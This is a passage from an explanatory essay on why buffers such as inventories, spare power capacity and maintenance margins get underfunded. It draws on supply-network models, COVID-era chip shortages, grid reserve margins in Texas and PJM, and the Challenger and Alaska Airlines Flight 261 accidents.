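In their model, a product needs several special inputs, and a firm has a few possible suppliers for each. Every relationship works with some probability, which the economists call its strength. A firm can produce only if, for every input, at least one relationship works and the supplier at the other end can produce too. If all relationships are equally strong, the share of firms that can produce after k steps of production is

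rₖ = (1 − (1 − x·rₖ₋₁)ˢ)ᵐ

where x is the strength of a relationship, s is the number of possible suppliers for each input, m is the number of inputs, and r₀ = 1 because the simplest firms need no special inputs.

Suppose each product needs two inputs, each input has two possible suppliers, and production takes fifteen steps. If each supplier relationship works 90% of the time, about 97% of firms at the last step can produce. That share falls to 87% if relationships work 85% of the time, and to below 0.1% if they work 80% of the time. In a very long chain, almost no firms at the last step can produce once relationships work less than about 84% of the time. Elliott and colleagues call such a threshold a precipice.

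The collapse happens because each firm needs both inputs. One failed supplier may have a substitute, but as more firms fail, it becomes more likely that both possible suppliers of some input have failed. A customer that needs that input then fails too, which makes the firms it supplies more likely to fail. If each product needed only one special input, 94% of firms could still produce at a strength of 80%.

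Firms can make their relationships stronger, for instance by anticipating problems or finding another supplier, but this costs money. Elliott and colleagues asked how much firms would spend on this if each pursued its own profit. When production is very profitable relative to the cost of relationships, firms spend enough to keep the network well away from the precipice. When it is much less profitable, the network can't operate. In a range of cases between these extremes, firms spend just enough to leave the network at the precipice. The network then copes well with separate accidents, such as a fire at one factory, but collapses if tighter credit or congested ports slightly weaken every relationship at once.

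A planner who cared about total welfare would never stop there, because a large risk would disappear if every firm spent a little more. But each firm in the model is too small to affect the network by itself. It pays the whole cost of a stronger relationship, while much of the benefit goes to its customers and their customers. Competition that lowers profits would presumably push more networks toward the edge.

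The model does not include inventories, but a stock of parts has much the same effect as a stronger relationship with a supplier, because a customer with two weeks of parts can keep working when a delivery is ten days late. The result is mathematical, and the economists did not measure how many real networks are near a precipice. But it suggests that a supply network's good record with isolated accidents is poor evidence of how it will cope with a widespread disruption.

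### Which shortages stock could have prevented

COVID-19 weakened many supply relationships at once, but it also changed what people bought, which contributed much to several shortages. Supply Chain Xchange's *Shortages aplenty* lists protective equipment, paper products, cleaning supplies, canned food, meat and exercise equipment among the goods that ran short. People at home bought exercise machines. Carmakers ran out of computer chips, a shortage Shirouzu traces to a surge in demand for electrical goods during lockdowns.

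More stock only delays a shortage of this kind. Suppose demand for a product rises by 30% and factories can't make any more. A stock equal to one week of normal sales fills the gap for a little over three weeks, and a month's stock fills it for a little over three months. If demand stays high for a year, both run out, and only extra production capacity would help. If a factory instead closes for two weeks and then reopens, two weeks' stock covers the whole interruption.

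Larger inventories were even a disadvantage early in the pandemic. *The role of inventory in firm resilience to the Covid‐19 pandemic* (Dodd and Liao, 2024) compared 3,429 listed American firms by the inventory they held before the pandemic. From January to March 2020, the share prices of firms with more inventory reacted worse to the growth in cases, mostly because of finished goods that customers had stopped buying. The effect was smaller for firms with Chinese suppliers, because inventory protected these firms while factories in China were closed.

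From May, demand recovered while supply problems spread, and the effect reversed. A firm whose stocks were one standard deviation larger had daily share returns about 0.06 percentage points higher, which would add up to roughly 11% by the end of the year. Firms with serious supply problems gained most. Dodd and Liao also found that larger stocks had hurt firms when demand fell after the attacks of September 2001 and in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The stock rule above leaves out this risk because it assumes customers will still want the product.

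Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that lean stocks made the interruptions worse. Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean found that French firms with larger stocks coped better with the lockdown in Wuhan (cited in Zhang and Doan, 2024, *Global Sourcing and Firm Inventory During the Pandemic*). In a model fitted to 2020–2022, Alessandria, Khan and colleagues found that shipping delays raised prices and emptied shelves more when stocks were already low. None of these researchers calculated what share of the shortages lean stocks caused. Low stocks probably explain much of the damage from closed factories and late ships, but much less of the year-long shortage of goods for which demand had suddenly risen.

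### Toyota's chips

Toyota, the company that made just-in-time production famous, had a large stock of chips when the pandemic began. An earthquake and tsunami in March 2011 had cut off many of its Japanese suppliers, and its production outside Japan took six months to return to normal. Toyota estimated that the disaster might affect its supply of more than 1,200 parts and materials, and listed 500 that needed a more secure supply.

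Chips were on the list because they take so long to make. According to Shirouzu, Toyota required its suppliers to hold two to six months' worth, depending on the time between order and delivery. This fits the stock rule, in which the best amount of stock grows in proportion to the length of a disruption. Parts makers such as Denso, chip makers and traders held the chips, but the stock mainly protected Toyota. Toyota therefore paid for it by giving back part of the price cuts it demands from suppliers every year. Such a contract deals directly with the problem of external cost, because the firm that would suffer from a shortage pays the supplier to prevent it.

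By early 2021 Volkswagen, General Motors, Ford, Honda and Stellantis had all slowed or stopped some production for lack of chips. Toyota raised its output and increased its profit forecast by 54%. Its stock of chips may not be the only reason, because the company had made its own chips for three decades and its engineers understood them unusually well.

The spokesman called the reserve of up to six months "a classic lean solution". The description was reasonable even for a reserve that large, because Toyota had used a disruption to find its worst bottleneck and had added stock there, while most other parts still arrived just in time. Suzanne de Treville, an operations researcher quoted by the supply chain managers' association ASCM (2023), similarly argues that a lean supply chain sometimes needs a buffer of stock or spare capacity.

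A buffer for one part does not protect against the loss of another. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that an earthquake in February 2021 disrupted other suppliers and forced Toyota to halt 14 production lines for two to four days. In August the company announced that it would cut September's output by 40% from its plan, and Rappler (2021) described it as the last major carmaker to make such cuts. Toyota built 512,765 vehicles in September, down from 841,915 a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Toyota's global output plunges on Southeast Asia supply-chain issues* (2021). The company blamed a shortage of certain parts after COVID-19 spread in Southeast Asia (*Changes to Production Plans for September and October 2021*, 2021). The stock had kept Toyota running for at least half a year longer than its rivals, but the disruption lasted longer than the stock did.

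### Whether the larger stocks lasted

Toyota kept its stockpile of chips for ten years after the earthquake, and the stockpile occasionally helped during typhoons and floods. It was less certain that other firms would keep larger stocks after COVID-19, though many began by building them. Zhang and Doan used a quarterly government survey of about 6,000 Japanese manufacturers and found that importers raised their stocks relative to firms that bought only in Japan. The rise was largest among firms that relied most on imports and among multinationals whose supplies from China had been interrupted.

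Some of this increase may not have been a buffer. In the car industry, stocks of half-finished goods rose most sharply, and a car waiting for a missing chip counts as stock. The survey data also end in mid-2021. In *From just-in-time to just-in-case*, a column on the research, Zhang and Doan called it premature to conclude that manufacturers had abandoned lean production.

In *Supply Chain Disruptions and Inventory Dynamics*, Dunn and Leibovici (2023) found that US firms still held large stocks of inputs in August 2023 and appeared to have moved away from just-in-time production. Part of the rise in stocks began long before the pandemic. Zhang and Doan cite research by Carreras-Valle showing that American manufacturers' stocks grew between 2005 and 2018 because firms bought more from China and had to allow for longer and less reliable deliveries. Firms that hold more stock for this reason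 are not necessarily safer than before.

A threat to supply does not always make firms hold more stock. *An Examination of the Tariff‐Induced “Tug of War” Between Inventory Buffering* (Paraskevas, Wiedmer and Craighead, 2025) compared firms in industries affected by the 2018 American tariffs with firms in other industries. The affected firms became leaner. Tariffs make imported stock more expensive, which may have outweighed firms' wish to hold more of it.

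A chip shortage tested carmakers' stocks in late 2025. The Dutch government had taken control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in the Netherlands, and China responded by stopping exports of Nexperia chips packaged in China. These simple chips are used in brakes, electric windows and many other parts, and Daily Sabah reports that they sell for fractions of a penny each. Within weeks the industry was running down its reserves. World Auto Forum's *Automakers hunt high and low for chips as supply crisis worsens* reported that Honda had stopped a Mexican plant and that Nissan had enough chips only until the first week of November.

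DW recalled that carmakers had promised to diversify their suppliers after the stoppages of 2021. Julie Boote, an analyst quoted in The Jerusalem Post, had also expected them to hold several months' worth of chips, because they had said they would. Nissan's chief performance officer, Guillaume Cartier, replied to such criticism by asking, "do you believe you will change all your suppliers in three years?" That is a fair defence of keeping the same suppliers, but a firm can stockpile cheap chips much faster than it can replace their manufacturer.

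External cost does not easily explain the lack of stock here. Suppose a car contains 500 such chips at two cents each, and a factory builds 1,000 cars a day. One day's supply costs $10,000 to buy and perhaps $2,000 a year to keep. If a lost day costs the carmaker $2 million in profit, and disruptions are as likely and as long as in the earlier example, the carmaker should hold about 78 days' supply in its own interest. A more likely explanation is that a carmaker may not know which chips it depends on until they stop arriving, because a modern car can contain thousands, many of them inside components that other firms assemble. Toyota's engineers had made sure they knew which chips the company depended on.

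Distributors' stocks gave the industry some slack, though they were never intended as a strategic reserve. They gave carmakers time to find other suppliers and approve replacement parts (S&P Global, 2025). Losses varied widely. *Nexperia-Krise*, in the Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin, puts them at 110,000 vehicles for Honda and 2,300 for Nissan. China later lifted most of the export ban, so a carmaker with a few more weeks of chips could have avoided much of the damage.

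Supply remained tight long after that. In July 2026, Nexperia hoped to resolve the main bottlenecks by the end of the year, according to IO+'s *Nexperia expects an end to chip shortages* (2026). In November, Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) reported that Nexperia was "totally oversubscribed" because suppliers were moving manufacturing capacity to parts for AI data centres. A stock of chips can keep a car factory running for some months of such a shortage, but after that someone needs spare manufacturing capacity.

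## Who pays for spare capacity: electricity reserve margins

A power grid depends on spare capacity even more than a car factory does, because it stores almost no electricity. Power plants have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it, and most grid batteries run down within a few hours. The grid's main buffer is therefore power plants that stand idle most of the time, and somebody has to pay for them even when they aren't running. One unit at the H.A. Wagner power station in Maryland may burn oil for no more than 438 hours a year, or 5% of the time. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Renews Emergency Order for Wagner Unit 4 Through Dec. 31* (2026) reports that the grid operator estimated in August 2026 that the unit had no hours left for the year, and that the US energy secretary has let it run longer in emergencies.

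The usual measure of spare capacity is the reserve margin, the percentage by which generating capacity exceeds expected peak demand. If expected peak demand is 100,000 megawatts and the plants can produce 120,000, the reserve margin is 20%. The spare plants cover breakdowns and errors in the demand forecast. PJM (2025), which operates the largest American grid, sets its target reserve margin so that supply should fall short on about one day in ten years.

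### A plant that runs five hours a year

Suppose fuel is free, a plant costs $100,000 per megawatt a year whether or not it runs, and customers lose $20,000 for every megawatt-hour they want but can't get. One more megawatt is worth having if the grid would otherwise run short for more than five hours a year, because five hours without that megawatt costs customers 5 × $20,000 = $100,000. If shortages total less than five hours a year, the extra plant costs more than it saves. The efficient amount of shortage is therefore five hours a year rather than zero.

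If the price of electricity rises to $20,000 during those five hours, the plant earns $100,000 and breaks even, so nobody has to order its construction. But regulators usually cap the price, partly because a large producer could otherwise hold back supply to drive it up. With a cap of $5,000, the plant earns only $25,000 in five hours and loses $75,000. Owners then close plants, or decline to build them, until shortages last 20 hours a year and the remaining plants break even. At that point another megawatt would still cost $100,000 a year and save customers $400,000, but no investor could make money from it.

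Economists call the $75,000 "missing money". PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) defines it as the gap between a plant's total costs and what it earns from selling energy and related services. Paul Joskow, Peter Cramton and Steven Stoft developed the argument in the 2000s. Joskow pointed out that price caps are only part of the problem, because the emergency measures grid operators use in a shortage also keep the price from rising as far as it should. Cramton and Stoft stressed that most customers don't see hourly prices and that the operator can't cut off households individually. A family that paid extra for reserves would lose power along with neighbours who had paid nothing, so it has little reason to pay.

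### Paying for energy or for readiness

Texas pays power plants mainly for the energy they sell. ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, does not buy capacity years in advance. The state relied instead on high prices during shortages, which were capped at $9,000 per megawatt-hour in early 2021.

PJM pays for energy too, but it also holds auctions in which owners promise to have capacity available in a future year in return for a fixed daily payment. In the example, a payment of about $205 per megawatt per day would replace the missing $75,000. The plant would then earn $100,000 a year, the same as if the energy price could rise to $20,000.

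A plant can earn the same amount on average under either method, but the risks differ. A Texas owner may earn little for years and then a great deal in one storm, and has to persuade a bank that the storm will come and that the state won't change the rules afterwards. PJM's payments are steadier, which makes a plant easier to finance, but PJM must decide years ahead how much capacity everyone needs. If its demand forecast is too high, customers pay for capacity they don't need.

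### The Texas blackout of February 2021

Winter Storm Uri reached Texas in mid-February 2021. At the worst point, ERCOT ordered utilities to cut off 20,000 megawatts of demand, the largest controlled blackout in American history. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days, according to the joint inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid. At least 210 people died, many from hypothermia or carbon monoxide poisoning.

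The inquiry found that 1,045 generating units in Texas and nearby states had broken down, lost output or failed to start. Freezing caused 44% of these failures, and fuel problems, mostly shortages of natural gas, caused 31%. Wells and gas-processing equipment had frozen too. Some gas facilities also lost electricity when utilities cut power to customers, which left power plants with even less fuel.

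The reserve margin did not reveal this weakness. Life:Powered's *ERCOT Still Has a Winter Reliability Problem* (2026), from an energy campaign at a conservative Texas think tank, calculates that Texas had an expected winter margin of 17.5% before the storm. A margin of that size works well when plants fail separately. Suppose a grid has 118 plants of equal size, needs 100 of them, and each has a 5% chance of being out of order. If failures are independent, the chance that too few plants work is less than one in 100,000. But if severe cold stops a third of the plants at once, only 79 are left. To get through the cold with spare plants alone, the grid would need 150 plants in total, a margin of 50%, which would cost far more than insulation and heaters.

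A cold spell in February 2011 had also frozen Texas plants and forced rolling blackouts, after which FERC and NERC recommended that owners install such protection. NERC turned the advice into a voluntary guideline. In 2021, about four-fifths of the freezing failures happened at temperatures that the units' stated designs should have withstood, so the protection existed on paper, much like the evacuation plans that Perrow called fantasy documents.

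Missing money doesn't explain this failure well. During the storm, the state regulator kept the price at $9,000 per megawatt-hour for about four days. A plant that ran for 80 hours at that price would have taken in $720,000 per megawatt, more than seven times the yearly cost of the plant in the example. An owner who expected one such storm every ten years had good reason to pay for insulation. Many owners evidently thought the storm less likely than that, or had no control over their gas supply. Owners also earned money only for the power they sold, while people in freezing homes suffered the greatest losses.

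### Whether the winter rules held

In 2021, the Texas legislature required power plants and important gas facilities to prepare for winter, with inspections and fines. A storm in December 2022 forced utilities in the Southeast to cut off customers, so the weakness was not limited to Texas. NERC's binding cold-weather rules took effect in stages from 2023.

Winter Storm Fern tested the rules in January 2026. FERC and NERC found in a review that preparation and coordination had improved, but *Five Winters After Uri* (Patel, 2026) reported that the system had still run "very close to the edge". In November, NERC judged most generators ready for extreme cold, but its president, Jim Robb, said serious winter risks remained (Walton, 2026, *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain*).

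Texas entered the winter of Storm Fern with a smaller reserve margin than in 2021. Life:Powered puts the margin at 10.1% and acknowledges that plants have performed much better in recent storms than they did during Uri. The smaller margin protected people better because its plants worked instead of freezing. The comparison is limited because demand on the worst night of Fern was only 70 to 75 gigawatts. Life:Powered argues that batteries would have run out if demand had exceeded 80 gigawatts.

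A new estimation method can raise a reported reserve margin without adding any generating capacity, though it may well be more accurate. For January 2027, ERCOT assumes that batteries will supply 58% of their rated output in the critical hours, up from 26% a year earlier. With the new figure, the margin is about the same as last winter's, but with the old one it would fall to 6.7%. Batteries averaged only about 6% overnight during Fern, although they could have supplied somewhat more. In Britain, the operator's winter margin of 9.5% would have been 8.4% under its previous method, according to Energy News Beat's *Grid Margin of Error* (2026).

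Texas also lowered its price cap to $5,000 after the 2021 storm. In the example, a plant then needs 20 hours of shortage to break even, up from 11. So although lawmakers made existing plants sturdier, the lower cap made spare plants less profitable. Lawmakers later set up public funding for new plants, so taxpayers now pay part of the cost that high prices were supposed to cover.

### How PJM's surplus became a shortage

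PJM's capacity price stayed low for years and then rose more than ninefold in one auction. The figures below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt per day | Target margin | Margin obtained | Capacity bought, at auction price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020/21 | $76.53 | 15.5% | 23.3% | $7.0 billion |
| 2022/23 | $50.00 | 14.9% | 19.9% | $3.9 billion |
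| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 17.7% | 20.4% | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 17.8% | 18.5% | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 18.6% | 18.9% | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 20.0% | 14.9% | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 20.0% | 14.7% | $16.4 billion |

The latest auction, in July 2026, left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of its requirement. PJM counts only the capacity it expects to be available at times of greatest risk, on average about 78% of what is installed, so the gap is equivalent to 8,716 megawatts of installed capacity. PJM emphasises that a shortfall means it will operate with thinner reserves and more risk, not that it will be unable to supply everyone.

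Part of the shortfall comes from a higher target. The 14.7% margin for 2028/29 would have exactly met the target for 2021/22, though the percentages are only roughly comparable because PJM has since changed how it counts plants. PJM now gives more weight to winter and to the risk of plants failing together, which does not seem excessive after the Texas blackouts.

A reserve margin can shrink because owners close plants or because demand grows. Suppose a grid has 180,000 megawatts of plants and a peak demand of 150,000, a margin of 20%. The margin falls to 15% if owners close 7,500 megawatts to save money, or if peak demand rises by about 6,500 megawatts. Closures at least save customers the cost of the plants, but when demand grows, existing customers lose part of their protection without saving anything.

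Owners closed about 54,000 megawatts of plants on PJM's grid between 2011 and 2023, many of them old coal units that had become too expensive to run or could not meet environmental rules. New gas plants replaced much of the capacity while demand stayed roughly flat. PJM considers the closures to have been economically efficient at the time, and the reserve margin was still above target in 2024/25. From 2024, demand forecasts rose sharply, mainly because of data centres, and the surplus that could have absorbed some of the growth was gone. PJM attributes the shortage primarily to demand.

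High prices can't quickly correct such a shortage. PJM estimates that a large data centre can begin drawing power within 12 to 18 months, while turbines and transformers for a new plant now take three to four years to arrive. Most projects that could have opened by June 2027 applied for a grid connection between 2015 and 2021, when spare capacity earned little. Since 2020, developers have cancelled about 24,000 megawatts of projects that already had connection agreements. The July auction attracted only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades.

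PJM and the governors of its states also agreed to cap prices in the capacity auctions, so the payments meant to make up for capped energy prices are now capped too. The last three auctions all reached the cap. PJM simulated the July auction without the cap and found that the price would have risen to about $555, adding $13.3 billion to the value of the capacity sold but obtaining only 77 more megawatts. The simulation used the offers owners had actually made, so it doesn't show how many more they would have made without a cap. It also leaves out plants that a higher price might attract in later years. Still, customers had little to gain from paying that price for capacity that investors couldn't build in time.

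Repeated intervention may discourage investors too. PJM acknowledges that developers hesitate to commit billions of dollars while the rules keep changing. Howland (2026), *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, quotes Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy, who warned of "an intervention doom loop".

### The dispute over NERC's forecast

NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (January 2026) found that 13 of 23 areas in North America faced problems supplying enough electricity over the next ten years. It projected that summer peak demand would grow by 224 gigawatts, 69% more than it had projected a year earlier, and that winter demand would grow by 245 gigawatts. Data centres accounted for most of the projected increase. According to Utility Dive, the areas at high risk within five years included PJM, Texas, parts of the Pacific Northwest and MISO, which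 operates the grid in much of the Midwest.

Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026), of the consultancy Grid Strategies, argue in *Review of NERC’s 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* that the assessment is too pessimistic. They wrote the review for four environmental groups, which generally oppose keeping coal plants open. Their best argument is that NERC counts a future power plant in its shortfall calculation only after the owner has signed a connection agreement, but counts a data centre at an earlier stage of planning. A developer may also apply in several places for a data centre it intends to build once.

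Brooks and colleagues cite an estimate that chip supply would limit American data centre growth to about 65 gigawatts by 2030, while utilities forecast about 90. They also object that NERC counts electricity imports only if they are under firm contracts. During Winter Storm Uri, MISO imported more than 13 gigawatts and passed 5 of them on to a neighbouring grid. When they count more imports and the plants most likely to be built, most of the shortfalls disappear.

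The forecast by Brooks and colleagues depends on plants opening on time. They apply past cancellation rates to the queue of proposed plants, but developers now also face long waits for equipment. Mark Olson, who manages NERC's reliability assessments, told Utility Dive that new capacity had fallen short of projections two years in a row. NERC concedes that newer forecasts from Texas and PJM show some data centres arriving late or not at all. Both sides agree that margins are tightening, and Brooks and colleagues identify delays in connecting plants as the greatest risk.

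Grid emergencies have become less frequent so far. Energy News Beat reports that operators declared the most serious level 26 times in 2022, 21 times in 2024 and 10 times in 2025. MISO expects enough capacity for the winter of 2026–27, with offers of 134.7 gigawatts against a forecast peak of 113.4, according to T&D World's *MISO Reports Sufficient Capacity for Winter 2026-2027*. These figures don't refute NERC's warning, which mostly concerns later years.

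NERC's newer winter assessment, from November 2026, found the grid better placed than a year earlier. But Walton (2026) reported in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* that parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England could run short if extreme weather coincided with bottlenecks in gas pipelines or power lines. A simple reserve margin counts gas plants even when they can't get gas, as it did in Texas.

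### The customers' case against paying more

A larger reserve margin isn't always worth its price. PJM's standard allows supply to fall short on one day in ten years. If that day brings five hours of shortage, the average is half an hour a year, while the efficient level in the example is five hours a year. At half an hour, the last megawatt costs $100,000 a year and saves customers about $10,000. The standard makes economic sense only if losing a megawatt-hour costs customers about $200,000. That is far too much for a short outage on a mild evening, but perhaps not for several days without heat in freezing weather.

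Customers pay the capacity price for every megawatt they buy at auction, including megawatts from old plants that would have stayed open for less. At $325 a day, each megawatt costs them about $119,000 a year. New Jersey's utility board said PJM's capacity prices were the main reason monthly household bills rose by $23 to $28 in 2025, according to Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (2026).

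Phillips reports in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs* that PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the capacity charges from the last four auctions, 46% of the total, to forecast demand from data centres. In late November 2026, consumer advocates from five states asked FERC to delay the next auction until PJM removed data centres from its forecast or FERC ruled on their complaint. PJM's board had rejected a delay two days earlier, arguing that buying less capacity would harm reliability when the grid was already short.

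The advocates are right to distrust the forecasts. PJM had planned to buy about 6,800 additional megawatts from new plants, on contracts of up to 15 years. After utilities lowered their forecasts, analysts at Jefferies said PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). At the maximum average price of $555 per megawatt per day, the original amount would have cost about $1.4 billion a year before any offsetting income, and the smaller amount would cost about $130 million. Brooks and colleagues add that many regulated utilities have an incentive to overstate growth, because they earn a return on what they build.

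But removing every data centre from the forecast would make it too low, because many of them will open and use the same reserves as everyone else. It would be fairer to make data centres pay for the reserves they require. *ANATOMY OF A DELAY* (mestes, 2026) recounts that the federal government and the governors of PJM's 13 states agreed on this principle in January 2026. PJM's first plan for the additional purchase would nevertheless have spread the cost across customers in each zone. FERC suspended that plan in September, largely over who should pay, and PJM's revised plan ties the charges to growth in large loads, according to Phillips in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*. If data centres also had to sign long contracts, they would pay for their own exaggerated forecasts.

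Some data centres could reduce the need for idle plants by using less power during shortages. PJM is developing rules for this, and Texas has given ERCOT authority to cut off new large users before an emergency. If a data centre accepted $5,000 per megawatt-hour to stop for five hours a year, the annual cost would be $25,000 per megawatt, a quarter of the cost of the plant in the example. But PJM cautions that data centre operators have not yet shown how much of their demand they can interrupt.

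## How quiet years make a buffer look unnecessary

People will pay for a buffer only if they believe they need it, and every year in which nothing goes wrong gives them a reason to doubt that they do. The doubt is partly justified, because a quiet year is some evidence that the danger is small. But the evidence is weak, and a year can also be quiet because the buffer worked.

Suppose a wall protects a town from its river. In a year when the water rises and the wall holds, the town's accounts show the cost of the wall and no flood damage. The accounts look the same in a year when the river stays low, so only someone who recorded the height of the water could tell the two years apart.

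When high water is rare, even a careful record of dry years is weak evidence that a flood wall works. If the river has a 2% chance of running high each year, a town with a useless wall still has a 67% chance of staying dry for twenty years. Twenty dry years are therefore only 1.5 times as likely with a perfect wall as with a useless one. An official who wants to stop repairing the wall can point to a town downstream that has no wall and is just as dry.

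### What twenty quiet years can prove

If the chance of a disaster is q every year, and the years are independent, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. At a yearly chance of 5%, twenty quiet years in a row happen 36% of the time. Statisticians often rule out a value only if it would make the observed record less than 5% likely. By that 95% confidence standard, twenty quiet years rule out only yearly chances above about 14%, or one disaster every seven years, since (1 − 0.139)²⁰ ≈ 0.05. Ruling out a yearly chance above 1% would take about 300 quiet years.

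A planner usually starts with some belief about the danger. Suppose she thinks the yearly chance of a disruption is 5%, and is as confident as if she had seen one disruption in twenty years. After twenty years without a disruption, it is as if she had seen one in forty years, so she correctly lowers her estimate to 2.5%. The table applies her estimates to the earlier stock example, in which a lost day costs the firm $400,000 and everyone, including the firm, a total of $2 million.

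| Quiet years | Estimated yearly chance | Best stock for the firm | Best stock for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 14 days | 46 days |
| 5 | 4.0% | 9 days | 42 days |
| 10 | 3.3% | 6 days | 38 days |
| 20 | 2.5% | none | 32 days |

The planner is reasoning correctly. If her starting belief is accurate for firms in general, those with twenty quiet years do face a lower risk on average, because some of them have unusually safe suppliers, though others have just been lucky. Among firms whose true risk is still 5%, more than a third will have twenty quiet years and give up all their stock.

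A single disruption then raises her estimate to 4.9% and the amount of stock the firm should hold to about 13 days' worth. So a firm that reasons correctly builds up stock after a disruption, lets it shrink in quiet years, and may have none when the next disruption comes.

The estimate can also fall faster than this. If a new manager never experienced the last disruption and holds the 5% estimate only as firmly as five years of data would justify, twenty quiet years lower it to 1%. At 1%, even the stock that would be best for everyone as a whole is only 14 days.

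### Fine-tuning and the space shuttle

These calculations assume that the danger stays the same while people learn about it. But organisations often respond to success by trimming their margins, which increases the danger. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, called this fine-tuning. Engineers and managers have partly conflicting goals, and both try to learn from experience. Repeated success makes them more confident of further success, so they keep adjusting the system. Starbuck and Milliken argued that these adjustments lower the real chance of success and continue until something serious fails.

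Suppose an organisation starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure each year and trims its margins after every quiet year, which raises that chance by half each time. After ten quiet years, the yearly chance is nearly 6%, 58 times what it was at the start. The probability of getting through those ten years without a failure is still 89%, so the organisation's safety record will probably have grown longer and more impressive while its operations became more dangerous.

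Starbuck and Milliken's case was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing everyone on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one booster rocket, letting hot gas escape. According to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an essay on how practice departs from procedure, O-rings had suffered damage on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, although the design goal was that no joint should fail.

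The shuttle's record was therefore quiet only for someone who counted lost shuttles rather than damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why the damage didn't stop the flights. She called the process the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a condition that their own standards would once have ruled out. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that engineers often saw a flight with damage followed by one with less or none, and concluded that they had understood and fixed the problem. They dismissed some unusual damage because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. When damage became frequent, they took its regularity as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Each safe return strengthened their belief that the damage was acceptable.

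Vaughan's account doesn't depend on staff being careless or dishonest. NASA stopped flights for problems it recognised as a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, and people across the agency knew about the O-rings. But the officials who reviewed each launch relied on analysis from the same engineers who had judged the O-rings safe to fly. NASA had also reduced its safety staff while launching more often.

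The 24 successful launches were poor evidence of safety. At 95% confidence, they ruled out only a chance of loss above about 12% per flight. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) reports that estimates of the chance of failure differed by a factor of more than 1,000. A run of 24 successes would happen 79% of the time if the chance was one in 100, and almost every time if it was one in 100,000. Engineers could hardly use the successes to tell which estimate was right, but they could have learned much more from the damaged seals.

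Even flights without damage can be useful evidence if someone records the conditions. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger was due to launch on an unusually cold morning, engineers and managers discussed its seals in a teleconference. Ranney (2012), in *Blind Spots in Learning and Inference*, explains that only two earlier flights with damage received much attention, one at 55°F and the other at 75°F. Comparing only those two made temperature look unimportant. The flights with undamaged seals had all been fairly warm, so a graph that included them would have suggested that cold was a risk.

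In 2003, NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* after a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights, and they had returned safely. Vaughan, who worked for the board that investigated the accident, writes that NASA made many improvements after *Challenger*, but some were undone in the following years. The safety offices at NASA's centres also still got their money from the activities they were supposed to check. These parallels support her view that replacing individual managers was not enough.

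### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

NASA's engineers at least examined the damaged seals, whereas Alaska Airlines inspected a critical part of its aircraft less and less often, which reduced its chances of seeing damage. The airline's Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people on board.

The aircraft, an MD-83, had a movable horizontal surface on its tail that controlled whether the nose pointed up or down. A threaded rod called a jackscrew turned inside a nut to move this surface. If the threads of the nut wore away, the pilots could lose control, because no other part did the same job. Mechanics greased the jackscrew to slow the wear and, at longer intervals, measured the play between screw and nut to check how worn the threads were.

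The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter from the US accident investigator to the aviation regulator, the FAA, traces how both intervals grew. In *Why we need new accident models*, Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who treats the accident as a case of drift, describes the scheduling behind the changes. Airlines group maintenance tasks into packages, such as the frequent "A check" and the much rarer "C check", and greasing moved from one package to another.

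| Year | Flight hours between greasings | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 500 | Starting point |
| 1988 | 1,000 | The airline abolished the B check and moved greasing to every eighth A check |
| 1991 | 1,200 | The airline lengthened the A check interval from 125 to 150 hours |
| 1994 | 1,600 | The airline lengthened the A check interval again, to 200 hours |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | Greasing became a separate task, due every eight months |

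The manufacturer, Douglas, originally specified greasing the jackscrew every 300 to 350 hours, though its later planning documents allowed 600 to 900. In 1991 and 1994, mechanics greased it less often only because the airline scheduled A checks less often. The NTSB could not find out what justification, if any, the airline had given for the changes before 1996. For the 1996 change, the airline cited Douglas's new recommendation of 3,600 hours. But the people who set that figure had not considered the original interval, and nobody had told Douglas's design engineers about the change.

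Wear measurements became less frequent in a similar way. They were due at every second C check, which meant every 5,000 flight hours in 1985, about 6,400 in 1988 and about 9,550 from 1996. The manufacturer recommended a maximum of 7,000 or 7,200 hours. The airline had begun to schedule C checks by the calendar, and its aircraft were flying more hours each month, so part of the increase happened without any decision about maintenance.

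To justify the 1996 extension of the C check, the airline gave the FAA the maintenance histories of five aircraft. The histories showed problems with the greasing of some wing doors and elevator hinge parts, so the airline scheduled that work more often. The jackscrew had no significant history of problems, so the airline moved its measurement to the longer interval with the rest of the check. The NTSB objected that a lack of maintenance history should not justify less frequent work on a critical part. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reported that, shortly after the crash, the airline justified its long greasing interval by citing "demonstrated reliability". The article found that some other carriers greased the part up to five times as often.

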